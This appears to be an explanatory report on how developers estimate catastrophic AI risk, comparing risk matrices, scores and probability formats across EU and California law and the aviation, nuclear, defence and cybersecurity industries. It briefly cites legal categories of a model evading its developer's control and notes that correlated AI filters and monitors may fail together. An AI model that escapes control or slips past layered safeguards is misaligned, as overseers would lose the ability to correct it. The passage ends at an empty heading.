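# Risk matrices, scores and numerical estimates for catastrophic and systemic AI risk

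## What is a risk estimate, and in what formats is it written?

A risk estimate is a statement of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers have long written such estimates for dams, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Companies that develop the most advanced AI models now write them too, for harms such as an AI-assisted biological attack, a large cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The European Union's AI Act gives them reason to do so, as does the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California enacted in September 2025 as Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

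Neither law specifies the format of the estimate. One developer may write "moderate", another may place the risk on a grid of probability against impact, and a third may publish a percentage and a sum in euros. The format determines how much of the developer's judgement reaches the regulator and what calculations anyone can do with the estimate.

### Probability and severity

The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). Describing a risk requires both. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, gives the example of a 50% chance of losing €100, which is a different risk from a 50% chance of losing €1,000.

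The fuller definition that engineers still cite comes from two American consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? Each answer produces a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is then the whole list of triplets:

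R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

A hazard, by contrast, is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much smaller in an ocean liner than in a rowboat. In the notation above, a hazard is a list of scenarios and consequences without probabilities. Much of what AI developers measure is hazard rather than risk. For example, a test that shows a model can help a novice grow a pathogen identifies a hazard. A risk estimate would also have to include how likely an attack is and how many people it would harm.

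Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to count a frequency, but Kaplan and Garrick's definition of probability doesn't require one. They define a *frequency* as the result of repeated trials, and a *probability* as a number for a state of knowledge, which frequencies serve only to calibrate. If a basket holds 1,000 numbered coupons, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. You can then use the same number to state your confidence about a horse race or a reactor accident. On this view, a lack of data is no reason to avoid probabilities, since probability is the tool for handling a lack of data. The argument establishes that a number for an unprecedented event has a meaning, but not that anyone's number is a good one.

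Risk therefore also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox held a rattlesnake that someone had put there. He would have said it was safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Likewise, a developer with unpublished test results and a regulator without them can in good faith give different estimates for the same model.

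Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents, had objected that a list of scenarios is never complete and that the dangerous ones may be those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a last row called "other" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it, which gives people a specific question to debate. But the row also needs a severity, and it is hard to say how bad an unnamed event would be. This row may account for a large share of the risk from AI, because analysts have far less operating experience with AI than with reactors.

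### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The AI Act attaches special duties to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, when they carry *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, safety, public security, public health or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model.

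Because the first condition depends on what the most advanced models can do, an ability that only the newest models have today may fall outside the definition once ordinary models have it too. The definition gives no number for probability or severity, so whoever writes the estimate must choose the units.

California's lawmakers did write numbers, but only for severity. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *catastrophic risk* is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

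- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. This last exclusion means that what counts is *uplift*, the danger that AI adds to what exists without it.

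The statute's only wording on probability is "foreseeable and material". A lawyer could argue either way about whether a catastrophe with a 1 in 2,000 chance per year is material. When developers with annual revenue above $500 million release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the results, but the law prescribes no format for either. New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

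The EU's definition of systemic risk could include a slow erosion of fundamental rights across millions of small decisions. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes it because the harm must come from one incident.

### Measure 3.4 of the EU Code of Practice

The most specific rule on formats is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter for the most advanced models, and assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under this chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories follow a sequence close to Kaplan and Garrick's. They identify systemic risks and write scenarios for them (what can happen). They gather background information, test the AI model and model the risk.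 Then, under Measure 3.4, they "estimate the probability and severity of harm".

Signatories may write this estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or "in other adequate formats". It may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Three examples follow in the text:

1. a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
2. a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high";
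3. a quantitative matrix, with a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros.

The measure does not rank these formats or require signatories to use a particular one under any condition. A single adjective and a full probability distribution are equally acceptable if the format is "adequate", which the measure does not define. The methods behind the estimate must be "at least state-of-the-art", but a developer could still report the result to the regulator as a single word, such as "moderate".

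The third example is better described as "semi-quantitative" than "quantitative", the drafters' term, because a range such as 1–10% is a category with numbers attached. It also lacks a time period. A 5% chance per year is a different claim from a 5% chance over a model's whole commercial life, which is why engineers normally state probability per unit of time, as the TU Delft chapter notes. None of the three examples is a probability distribution, although the measure allows one.

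Some specialists would not call the first two examples risk analysis. Paté-Cornell (2025), an engineer at Stanford University, reserves that term for methods with numerical results. She says a qualitative assessment generally ends in an adjective ("small") or a comparison with another risk.

This freedom makes companies harder to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found in October 2026 that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across developers because methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ. The finding concerns evaluations, the tests that feed an estimate, so it does not isolate the effect of the estimate's own format, but it does show the difficulty regulators face. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August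 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Ordinal and ratio scales

The difference between "moderate" and "2% per year" is a difference in scale type, and the type decides which arithmetic makes sense.

An *ordinal scale* puts categories in order but does not define the distances between them. For example, "critical" is worse than "high", and "high" is worse than "moderate", but not by any defined amount. People can rank items on such a scale, count the items in each category and find the median rating. Adding, averaging or multiplying the ratings is not valid, even if the categories are numbered.

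When reviewers' verbal ratings are converted to numbers and averaged, the choice of numbers can change which risk ranks higher, even though that choice is arbitrary as long as it keeps the words in order. Suppose two reviewers rate two risks on a scale of very low, low, moderate, high and critical, numbered 1 to 5. The first risk receives "low" and "high", and the second receives "moderate" twice, so both average 3. If the same words are numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, the first risk averages 6 and the second 3. If they are numbered 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11, the first risk averages 6 and the second 9.

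A *ratio scale* has a fixed unit and a true zero. Money and probability are both measured on ratio scales, so 20% is ten times 2%, and €50 billion is 25 times €2 billion. Converting euros into dollars multiplies every amount by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same. Analysts can therefore add, average and multiply values on these scales. Multiplying a yearly probability by a loss in euros, for example, gives a result in euros per year.

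Ranges are less precise than single numbers, but an analyst can still calculate with them. If the probability of an event is "1–10% per year" and the loss would be "€10–100 billion", multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives an expected loss of between €100 million and €10 billion per year. The resulting range is often this wide. A score of "4 out of 5" looks more like a number but permits much less arithmetic, unless its author has tied each point to a range.

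### Three invented risks

Three invented risks can serve as test cases. Each is a single scenario with one yearly probability and one loss.

| Risk | Probability per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Probability per year of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | €2 billion | €0.4 billion | 22.05% |
| B | 2% | €50 billion | €1 billion | 2.05% |
| C | 0.05% | €5 trillion | €2.5 billion | 0.05% |

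If the losses are property damage from single incidents, all three exceed California's $1 billion threshold, although C's loss is 2,500 times A's. The threshold separates catastrophic risks from ordinary ones but doesn't rank the risks above it.

The fourth column holds the *expected loss*, which is probability multiplied by severity, summed over the possible outcomes:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

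The three risks together have an expected loss of €3.9 billion per year. Risk A is the most probable but has the smallest expected loss. Risk C, which would occur once in 2,000 years on average if conditions never changed, accounts for almost two thirds of the total.

In most years these risks cause no loss, and in a very few they cause a ruinous one, so nobody will ever observe a year with a loss of €3.9 billion. This is why Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" in favour of "probability *and* consequence". Multiplication treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match, but Kaplan and Garrick found the two "clearly not the same thing at all". A government could pay a guaranteed bill of €1 billion every year out of its budget. Risk B has the same expected loss but would cause a €50 billion loss without warning.

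They proposed instead to draw the risk as a curve, now usually called an *exceedance curve*, which shows the probability that losses exceed each given size. To draw it, an analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst, as in the last column of the table. This produces a curve shaped like a staircase. The sums assume that no two of the three scenarios happen in the same year. The chance of losing more than €1 billion in a year is 22.05%, the chance of losing more than €10 billion is 2.05%, and the chance of losing more than €1 trillion is 0.05%. Since the losses run from billions to trillions, analysts draw both axes on logarithmic scales, where each mark is ten times the one before.

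The area under the staircase, on linear axes, is again the expected loss of €3.9 billion per year. A reader can therefore calculate the expected loss from the curve, but not the reverse.

### Risk B in each format

Measure 3.4 would allow a developer who believes that risk B has a 2% chance per year of causing a €50 billion loss to report it in any of the following ways.

| Format | Risk B in that format | Expected loss that a reader can work out |
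|---|---|---|
| Word | "High" | None |
| Qualitative matrix | "Probability: unlikely", "impact: high" | None |
| Numerical ranges | 1–10% per year, €10–100 billion | €0.1–10 billion per year |
| Expected loss | €1 billion per year | €1 billion per year |
| Probability distribution | 98% no loss, 2% a loss of €50 billion, per year | €1 billion per year |
| Exceedance curve | 2% per year for every loss below €50 billion, then zero | €1 billion per year |

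A regulator who sees only the word "high" learns only that B ranks above whatever the same developer calls "moderate". The regulator can't tell whether the rating reflects high likelihood or high severity, which is the main thing to know about B because one is high and the other is low.

A qualitative matrix rates likelihood and severity separately. The regulator can see that B is a rare and severe event, which suggests different precautions from those for a frequent and mild one. But the ratings don't show how likely or how severe the event is in numbers. A 0.1% chance of a €500 billion loss and a 5% chance of a €10 billion loss could both be rated rare and severe. Many matrices also give each cell an overall risk level. If a developer publishes only that level, the regulator is back to a single word that doesn't distinguish likelihood from severity.

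Giving each band a numerical range restores the approximate sizes. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the usual arrangement, in which each band is ten times the one before. With tenfold bands on both axes, risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell. B's cell, for example, runs from €0.1 billion to €10 billion per year, and the reader can't tell where in the cell B lies. A and C fall in cells with identical risk ranges, which is one source of the ranking errors that matrices can produce.

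The expected loss is precise and compact, and it lets readers compare B with A, C or the cost of a safeguard. But it doesn't show that the loss would come all at once.

A probability distribution keeps both the chance and the size of a loss. It is more informative than a single pair of numbers when the size of the loss is uncertain, as it would be in any real case. Suppose that €50 billion is only the average, and that B has a 1% chance per year of costing €20 billion, a 0.6% chance of €50 billion and a 0.4% chance of €125 billion. The expected loss is still €1 billion per year, but the distribution also shows what the shorter formats cannot, that a loss two and a half times the average is possible and contributes half of the expected loss.

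For B alone, the exceedance curve contains the same information in cumulative form, and it is easier to use for questions about limits. In the version with three possible losses, the chance of losing more than €30 billion in a year is 1%, and the chance of losing more than €100 billion is 0.4%. When analysts combine several risks into one curve, however, it no longer shows the separate scenarios. The combined curve for A, B and C has a step at €50 billion but doesn't show which event causes it, so a safety team could not use the graph to answer the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions or to tell what to prevent.

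A curve in euros also leaves out deaths, unless its author has put a price on them. California's definition covers both deaths and financial damage. For such cases, Kaplan and Garrick replaced the curve with a surface that has one axis for each type of damage.

Kaplan and Garrick also thought that even a complete curve was "not a big enough concept", because its author may be unsure of the probabilities. Suppose three experts put B's chance at 0.2%, 2% and 10% per year. B's expected annual loss then ranges from €0.1 billion to €5 billion. A developer who draws only the middle curve hides this disagreement, so Kaplan and Garrick would draw the whole family of curves.

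## How do other safety-critical industries score and quantify risk?

The scores, matrices and probability distributions that Measure 3.4 permits predate general-purpose AI. Weapons engineers, car makers and emergency planners mostly sort risks into categories or give them points, often with numbers attached. Aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators also calculate probabilities, because they know more about how their equipment fails and because their regulators expect it.

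### The US military risk matrix

American weapons programmes use a matrix from a standard known as MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). An amended version from September 2023 is the current one, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The 2012 text has four categories of severity, and any one of the listed harms is enough to put a hazard in a category:

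- **Catastrophic:** a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
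- **Negligible:** a lesser injury, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000.

Engineers combine the severity with one of five levels of probability and read off the risk level.

| Probability | Example value | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
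| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. Training, warnings and protective equipment can't move a hazard there.

The example probabilities come from a non-binding appendix and have no meaning without a unit of exposure, such as one flight hour, one missile firing or the life of one vehicle. Each programme must therefore document its own numerical definitions. The US Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on frequency. Without such data, engineers use verbal descriptions, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for "occasional".

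Programmes may also adapt the matrix if they get formal approval. One US Air Force unit counts every "medium" cell as "low", so the risks it labels low include improbable accidents that would kill someone. Readers therefore need to know which matrix a label came from.

With an exposure period of one year, the invented risks A and B are both "high" in this matrix. Risk C is only "serious", although its expected loss is more than six times A's. The severity axis can't separate the three risks because any loss above $10 million counts as catastrophic, and California's $1 billion threshold can't separate them either.

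### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one way to find the hazards that a matrix ranks. Engineers take each part of a product, list the ways it can fail and work out what each failure would do to the whole. The US military issued a procedure for this in 1949, and car makers later adopted it widely.

In the traditional version, a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. The detection scale runs backwards, so a 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. The product of the three ratings is the *risk priority number*:

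RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The product of the three ordinal ratings, for severity, occurrence and detection, lies between 1 and 1,000. A brake hose that can burst might get 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which gives 108. A rattling door panel with ratings of 3, 9 and 4 also gets 108. The two failures therefore rank as equally urgent, although only the brake hose could kill the driver. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the number in their joint handbook with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority and gives severity the most weight.

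FMEA depends on having a list of parts. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, a complete part-by-part analysis of modern microcircuits is not practical even in aircraft. Engineers analyse functions instead and make more cautious assumptions to compensate for the lost detail.

### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and factories rely on electronic systems that respond when something goes wrong, for instance by closing a valve when pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, an international standard first published in the late 1990s, grades the reliability of these safety functions on a scale of four *safety integrity levels* (SILs).

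| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions used rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a reactor vessel in a chemical plant overheats once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate an explosion at most once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which requires SIL 3.

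A SIL measures a safeguard, so it is only one input to a risk estimate. The engineer still needs to know how often the vessel overheats and how much harm an explosion would cause. A company can't claim a high level from a calculation alone, because the standard also requires backup hardware and a disciplined development process, and these requirements are stricter at higher levels.

### The UK National Risk Register

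The UK government uses a matrix for whole-country emergencies, from floods to terrorist attacks. It published the latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once highly unlikely variations have been set aside. The matrix has five likelihood bands and five impact bands. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, gives these examples for deaths and economic cost:

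| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 1,000 | Tens of billions |

UK officials score the likelihood and impact of each national risk separately. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including disruption to essential services and damage to the environment. Officials also rate their confidence and show the uncertainty as lines around each risk's position on the matrix. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places a future pandemic in the 5–25% likelihood band with a catastrophic impact.

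The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Two risks with the same annual chance can therefore score differently on the same matrix. Risk B has a 2% chance per year, which comes to 9.6% over five years and 4% over two, so it would score 4 for likelihood as an accident and 3 as an attack.

AI has no cell of its own in the register's matrix because the government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change. The government assesses chronic risks separately because it considers probabilistic impact assessments less effective for them. Officials must still consider how AI worsens the sudden emergencies in the register, for example by automating cyberattacks. Excluding AI makes more sense for gradual social change than for a single AI-assisted attack, which would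 be an emergency like the others in the register.

### CVSS scores for software flaws

Security teams face thousands of newly discovered software flaws each year and have to decide which to fix first. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Scores of 0.1–3.9 are low, 4.0–6.9 medium, 7.0–8.9 high and 9.0–10 critical.

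Version 3.1, which is still in wide use, calculates the score from a short list of multiple-choice answers. Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit easily, without an account and without tricking a user, and that gives the attacker full control of the affected software. The published weights for those answers give:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

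The sum is 9.76, which the rules round up to 9.8. The weights in the formula are the designers' judgements about which flaws are worse, so the score is not a measurement, despite its decimal place. Version 4.0, released in 2023, dropped this formula and derives its scores from experts' rankings of groups of flaws.

The CVSS base score measures a flaw's severity and doesn't include the probability that anyone will attack it. A company that ranks its repairs by CVSS alone may therefore spend its time on flaws that no attacker uses. FIRST publishes a separate estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that cybersecurity's scoring and modelling frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities. A more capable AI model could make an old flaw easier to exploit even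 if the flaw hasn't changed.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft certification ties each class of failure to a maximum probability. The FAA sets these limits for the systems of large aircraft:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
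| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The binding regulation contains the words in the third column, but the numbers come from guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show compliance. "Extremely improbable" also has a verbal definition, which is that nobody expects the failure to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. At one failure per billion hours, the expected number of failures is 0.09, which roughly agrees with the verbal definition.

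Engineers calculate such a rate from component failure rates and redundancy, because no manufacturer could confirm it by testing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If two independent computers each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail during the same one-hour flight about once in a billion flights.

The 10⁻⁹ figure began as a rough allocation. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft certified with them, together with the other requirements,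 have proved acceptably safe over decades of service.

The FAA does not assign a probability to every danger. It does not consider it feasible to quantify pilot errors, so specialists check whether the crew can recognise a problem and respond in time. Emergency evacuation equipment is exempt from the probability rule because evacuations vary too much to define the scenarios, so the FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. Its list of external events includes bird strikes and lightning but not sabotage.

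### Farmer's curve

Reactor designers originally had to show that a plant could withstand a "maximum credible accident". This approach classed every accident as either credible or incredible, so the accidents a plant had to withstand depended on where someone drew the line.

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed using a graph to judge reactor safety. One axis showed the amount of radioactive iodine an accident would release and the other showed the accident's frequency, both on logarithmic scales. Farmer drew a sloping limit line across the graph, and a reactor's possible accidents had to lie below it. For a release ten times as large, the permitted frequency fell by a factor of about 32 (10 to the power 1.5), whereas a factor of 10 would have kept the expected loss equal.

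If this slope were applied to money, the invented risks would compare quite differently than they do by expected loss. C's loss is 100 times B's, so C would have to be 1,000 times rarer than B to be equally close to the limit, but it is only 40 times rarer. The steeper slope reflects a judgement that one very large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total harm, and reactor data cannot prove that judgement right or wrong.

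### The Reactor Safety Study

To use Farmer's graph, an analyst needs a frequency for accidents that have never happened. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) provided a method in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, led the study for the US government. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to analyze catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

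An *event tree* runs forwards from a starting event, such as a broken pipe. It branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails, and each path ends in an outcome. A *fault tree* runs backwards from one unwanted event, such as a loss of emergency cooling, to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. These causes are combined through AND gates, where all the causes below the gate must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough.

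Here is a small invented example. A plant has two emergency cooling pumps, and either one is enough. Each fails to start once in 100 attempts. Both need the same power supply, which fails once in 10,000 attempts. Cooling is lost if both pumps fail (an AND gate) or if the power fails (an OR gate). If the failures are independent, the probability is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0002

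The fault tree's result then goes into an event tree. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and, if cooling fails, the containment building lets radioactive material escape one time in 10.

| Cooling | Containment | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe shutdown | About 1 in 1,000 years |
| Fails | Holds | Damaged reactor core, little release | About 1 in 5.6 million years |
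| Fails | Fails | Large release | About 1 in 50 million years |

The analyst has estimated a frequency of once in 50 million years without observing any event rarer than one in 10,000. The calculation also shows where to spend money. Half of the risk comes from the shared power supply, so adding a third pump would at most halve the total risk.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose that 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mistake by the same maintenance crew. The probability of losing cooling then rises from 0.0002 to about 0.0007, and a large release becomes about three and a half times as likely, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

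Rasmussen's team applied this method to two real plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The summary estimated that 100 reactors had a one in a million chance per year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The team estimated that its figures for early deaths could be too high or too low by a factor of about 5 for probability and 4 for consequences.

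### The Lewis review and the US safety goals

Critics doubted that anyone could know these numbers so precisely, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". It criticised the statistics, the shortage of data and the treatment of failures with a common cause. It also found that the study's summary described the contents poorly and gave readers too much confidence in the results.

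The group nevertheless endorsed fault and event trees and recommended that the regulator use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it kept the method. A tree can show that a shared power supply matters more than a third pump even if its absolute frequencies are wrong, although a large enough error in one branch would change that ranking.

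The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For people who live near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death from other causes, and plant operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from other causes. Because such small health effects are hard to calculate, NRC staff use substitute targets, such as reactor core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The goals guide the NRC's decisions, but a plant that meets them must still follow every other safety rule.

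### Fixed design requirements

Those other rules include requirements that apply regardless of the calculated probability. An aircraft manufacturer must assume that any single component will fail and show that the result would not be catastrophic, even if it calculates the chance of that failure as one in a trillion. The FAA doesn't allow probabilistic methods for deciding that a single failure is too implausible to consider. American reactors must likewise be able to perform their main safety functions after any single failure.

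In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the wider range of risks. The guarantees protect against errors in the probabilities. For example, if an analyst overlooks a shared cause of failure in the two pumps, a rule requiring separate power supplies still reduces the danger.

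Several of these industries treat software differently. The US Department of Defense says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data. Engineers therefore replace the probability axis of the matrix with the software's degree of control. The top category is software that controls potentially dangerous hardware where no planned intervention could happen in time to prevent an accident. Severity and control together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs, not its risk level.

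Aviation and IEC 61508 both require a more rigorous development process when an error would have worse consequences. The industries with the most experience of quantifying risk therefore generally don't put a failure rate on ordinary software, even though people write it line by line and can inspect it. This is a serious objection to any precise failure probability for an AI model, but a weaker objection to quantifying the whole scenario, because these industries still estimate the risk of an accident in a system that contains software.

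### Which conditions hold for general-purpose AI?

Rasmussen's method needed known components, and developers have no equivalent parts list for an AI model. Touzet and colleagues point out that a model's internal structure results from fitting a vast number of variables to data, whereas an aircraft consists of parts that people designed and can interpret separately. The safeguards around a model are easier to list, so a developer can draw a fault tree in which an attack succeeds only if the model complies, an input filter misses the request and a monitoring team fails to react.

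The developer would then have to justify multiplying those probabilities. Two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same request, and an attacker will search for such a request. In aviation, the FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, many layers of AI safeguards might count as a single layer.

Like AI developers, the reactor analysts of 1975 had no record of catastrophic accidents, but they did have failure records for pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers have test results and extensive records of ordinary use. These can inform some branches of a tree, but they provide little evidence of how many people would attempt an attack or how far they would get.

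The data also go out of date quickly. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, whereas a pump of the same design behaves much the same from one plant to the next. Aircraft manufacturers may rely on an earlier system's service history only if the new system is very similar in design and use. For novel systems without adequate data, the FAA expects extra caution in the analysis or the design, which manufacturers can later justify relaxing with evidence collected in service. AI developers could similarly release a model to a few users first, but they would learn much less about rare and deliberate failures than about frequent, minor ones.

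An industry that starts with poor data can collect better data later. Since 1984, American reactor operators have had to report significant events to the NRC in a standard form, which gave later analysts much of the data that Rasmussen's team lacked. Regulators can make such data available to some extent, at least for near misses.

Bounded operation is the condition that general-purpose AI meets least. An aircraft's flight manual sets limits on speed, altitude and weather, so engineers need to analyse only what can happen within or near those limits. Jackson and colleagues say the crucial difference is that analysts in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system fails, while frontier AI has general abilities and works in open-ended environments. A developer could restore some bounds by limiting a model to one task with fixed tools, but would then be estimating the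 risk of that product, not of the general model that the EU's rules cover.

Deliberate misuse widens the gap, since the aviation figures exclude sabotage, but its likelihood can still be estimated. The UK government does this for terrorist attacks and cyberattacks by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. It gives the likelihood over the next two years in broad percentage bands, which are much less precise than a rate of one in a billion.

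The FAA must be satisfied with a manufacturer's evidence before it certifies an aircraft type, and the NRC licenses each reactor. The EU's AI Office can demand information and enforce the law, but a developer doesn't need its approval before releasing a model. The FAA also publishes probabilities for various weather and operating conditions, which any manufacturer may use in its safety analysis without further justification. Measure 3.4 provides no such common figures, so two developers can assume different numbers of capable attackers and report different risks for equally dangerous models.

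## When does a risk matrix rank risks wrongly?

Organisations use risk matrices to decide which risks to deal with first. A matrix can put risks in exactly the wrong order, even when its author knows every probability and loss. For example, suppose a developer places the invented risks A, B and C in a five-by-five matrix. The matrix uses five bands of financial loss and the likelihood bands of the UK National Risk Register, applied to a single year.

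| Rank | Probability per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below €10 million |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | €10–100 million |
| 3 | 1–5% | €100 million–1 billion |
| 4 | 5–25% | €1–10 billion |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above €10 billion |

Many organisations multiply the two ranks to get a score.

| Risk | Likelihood rank | Loss rank | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 16 | €0.4 billion |
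| B | 3 | 5 | 15 | €1 billion |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | €2.5 billion |

The scores rank A first and C last, but C has the largest expected loss and A the smallest. A safety team that worked down the list of scores would start with A and might never reach C.

A measure that gives extra weight to huge losses, such as the slope of Farmer's limit line, would also rank C first and A last. The matrix's order would suit only someone who cared mainly about how often losses occur.

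### Open-ended bands

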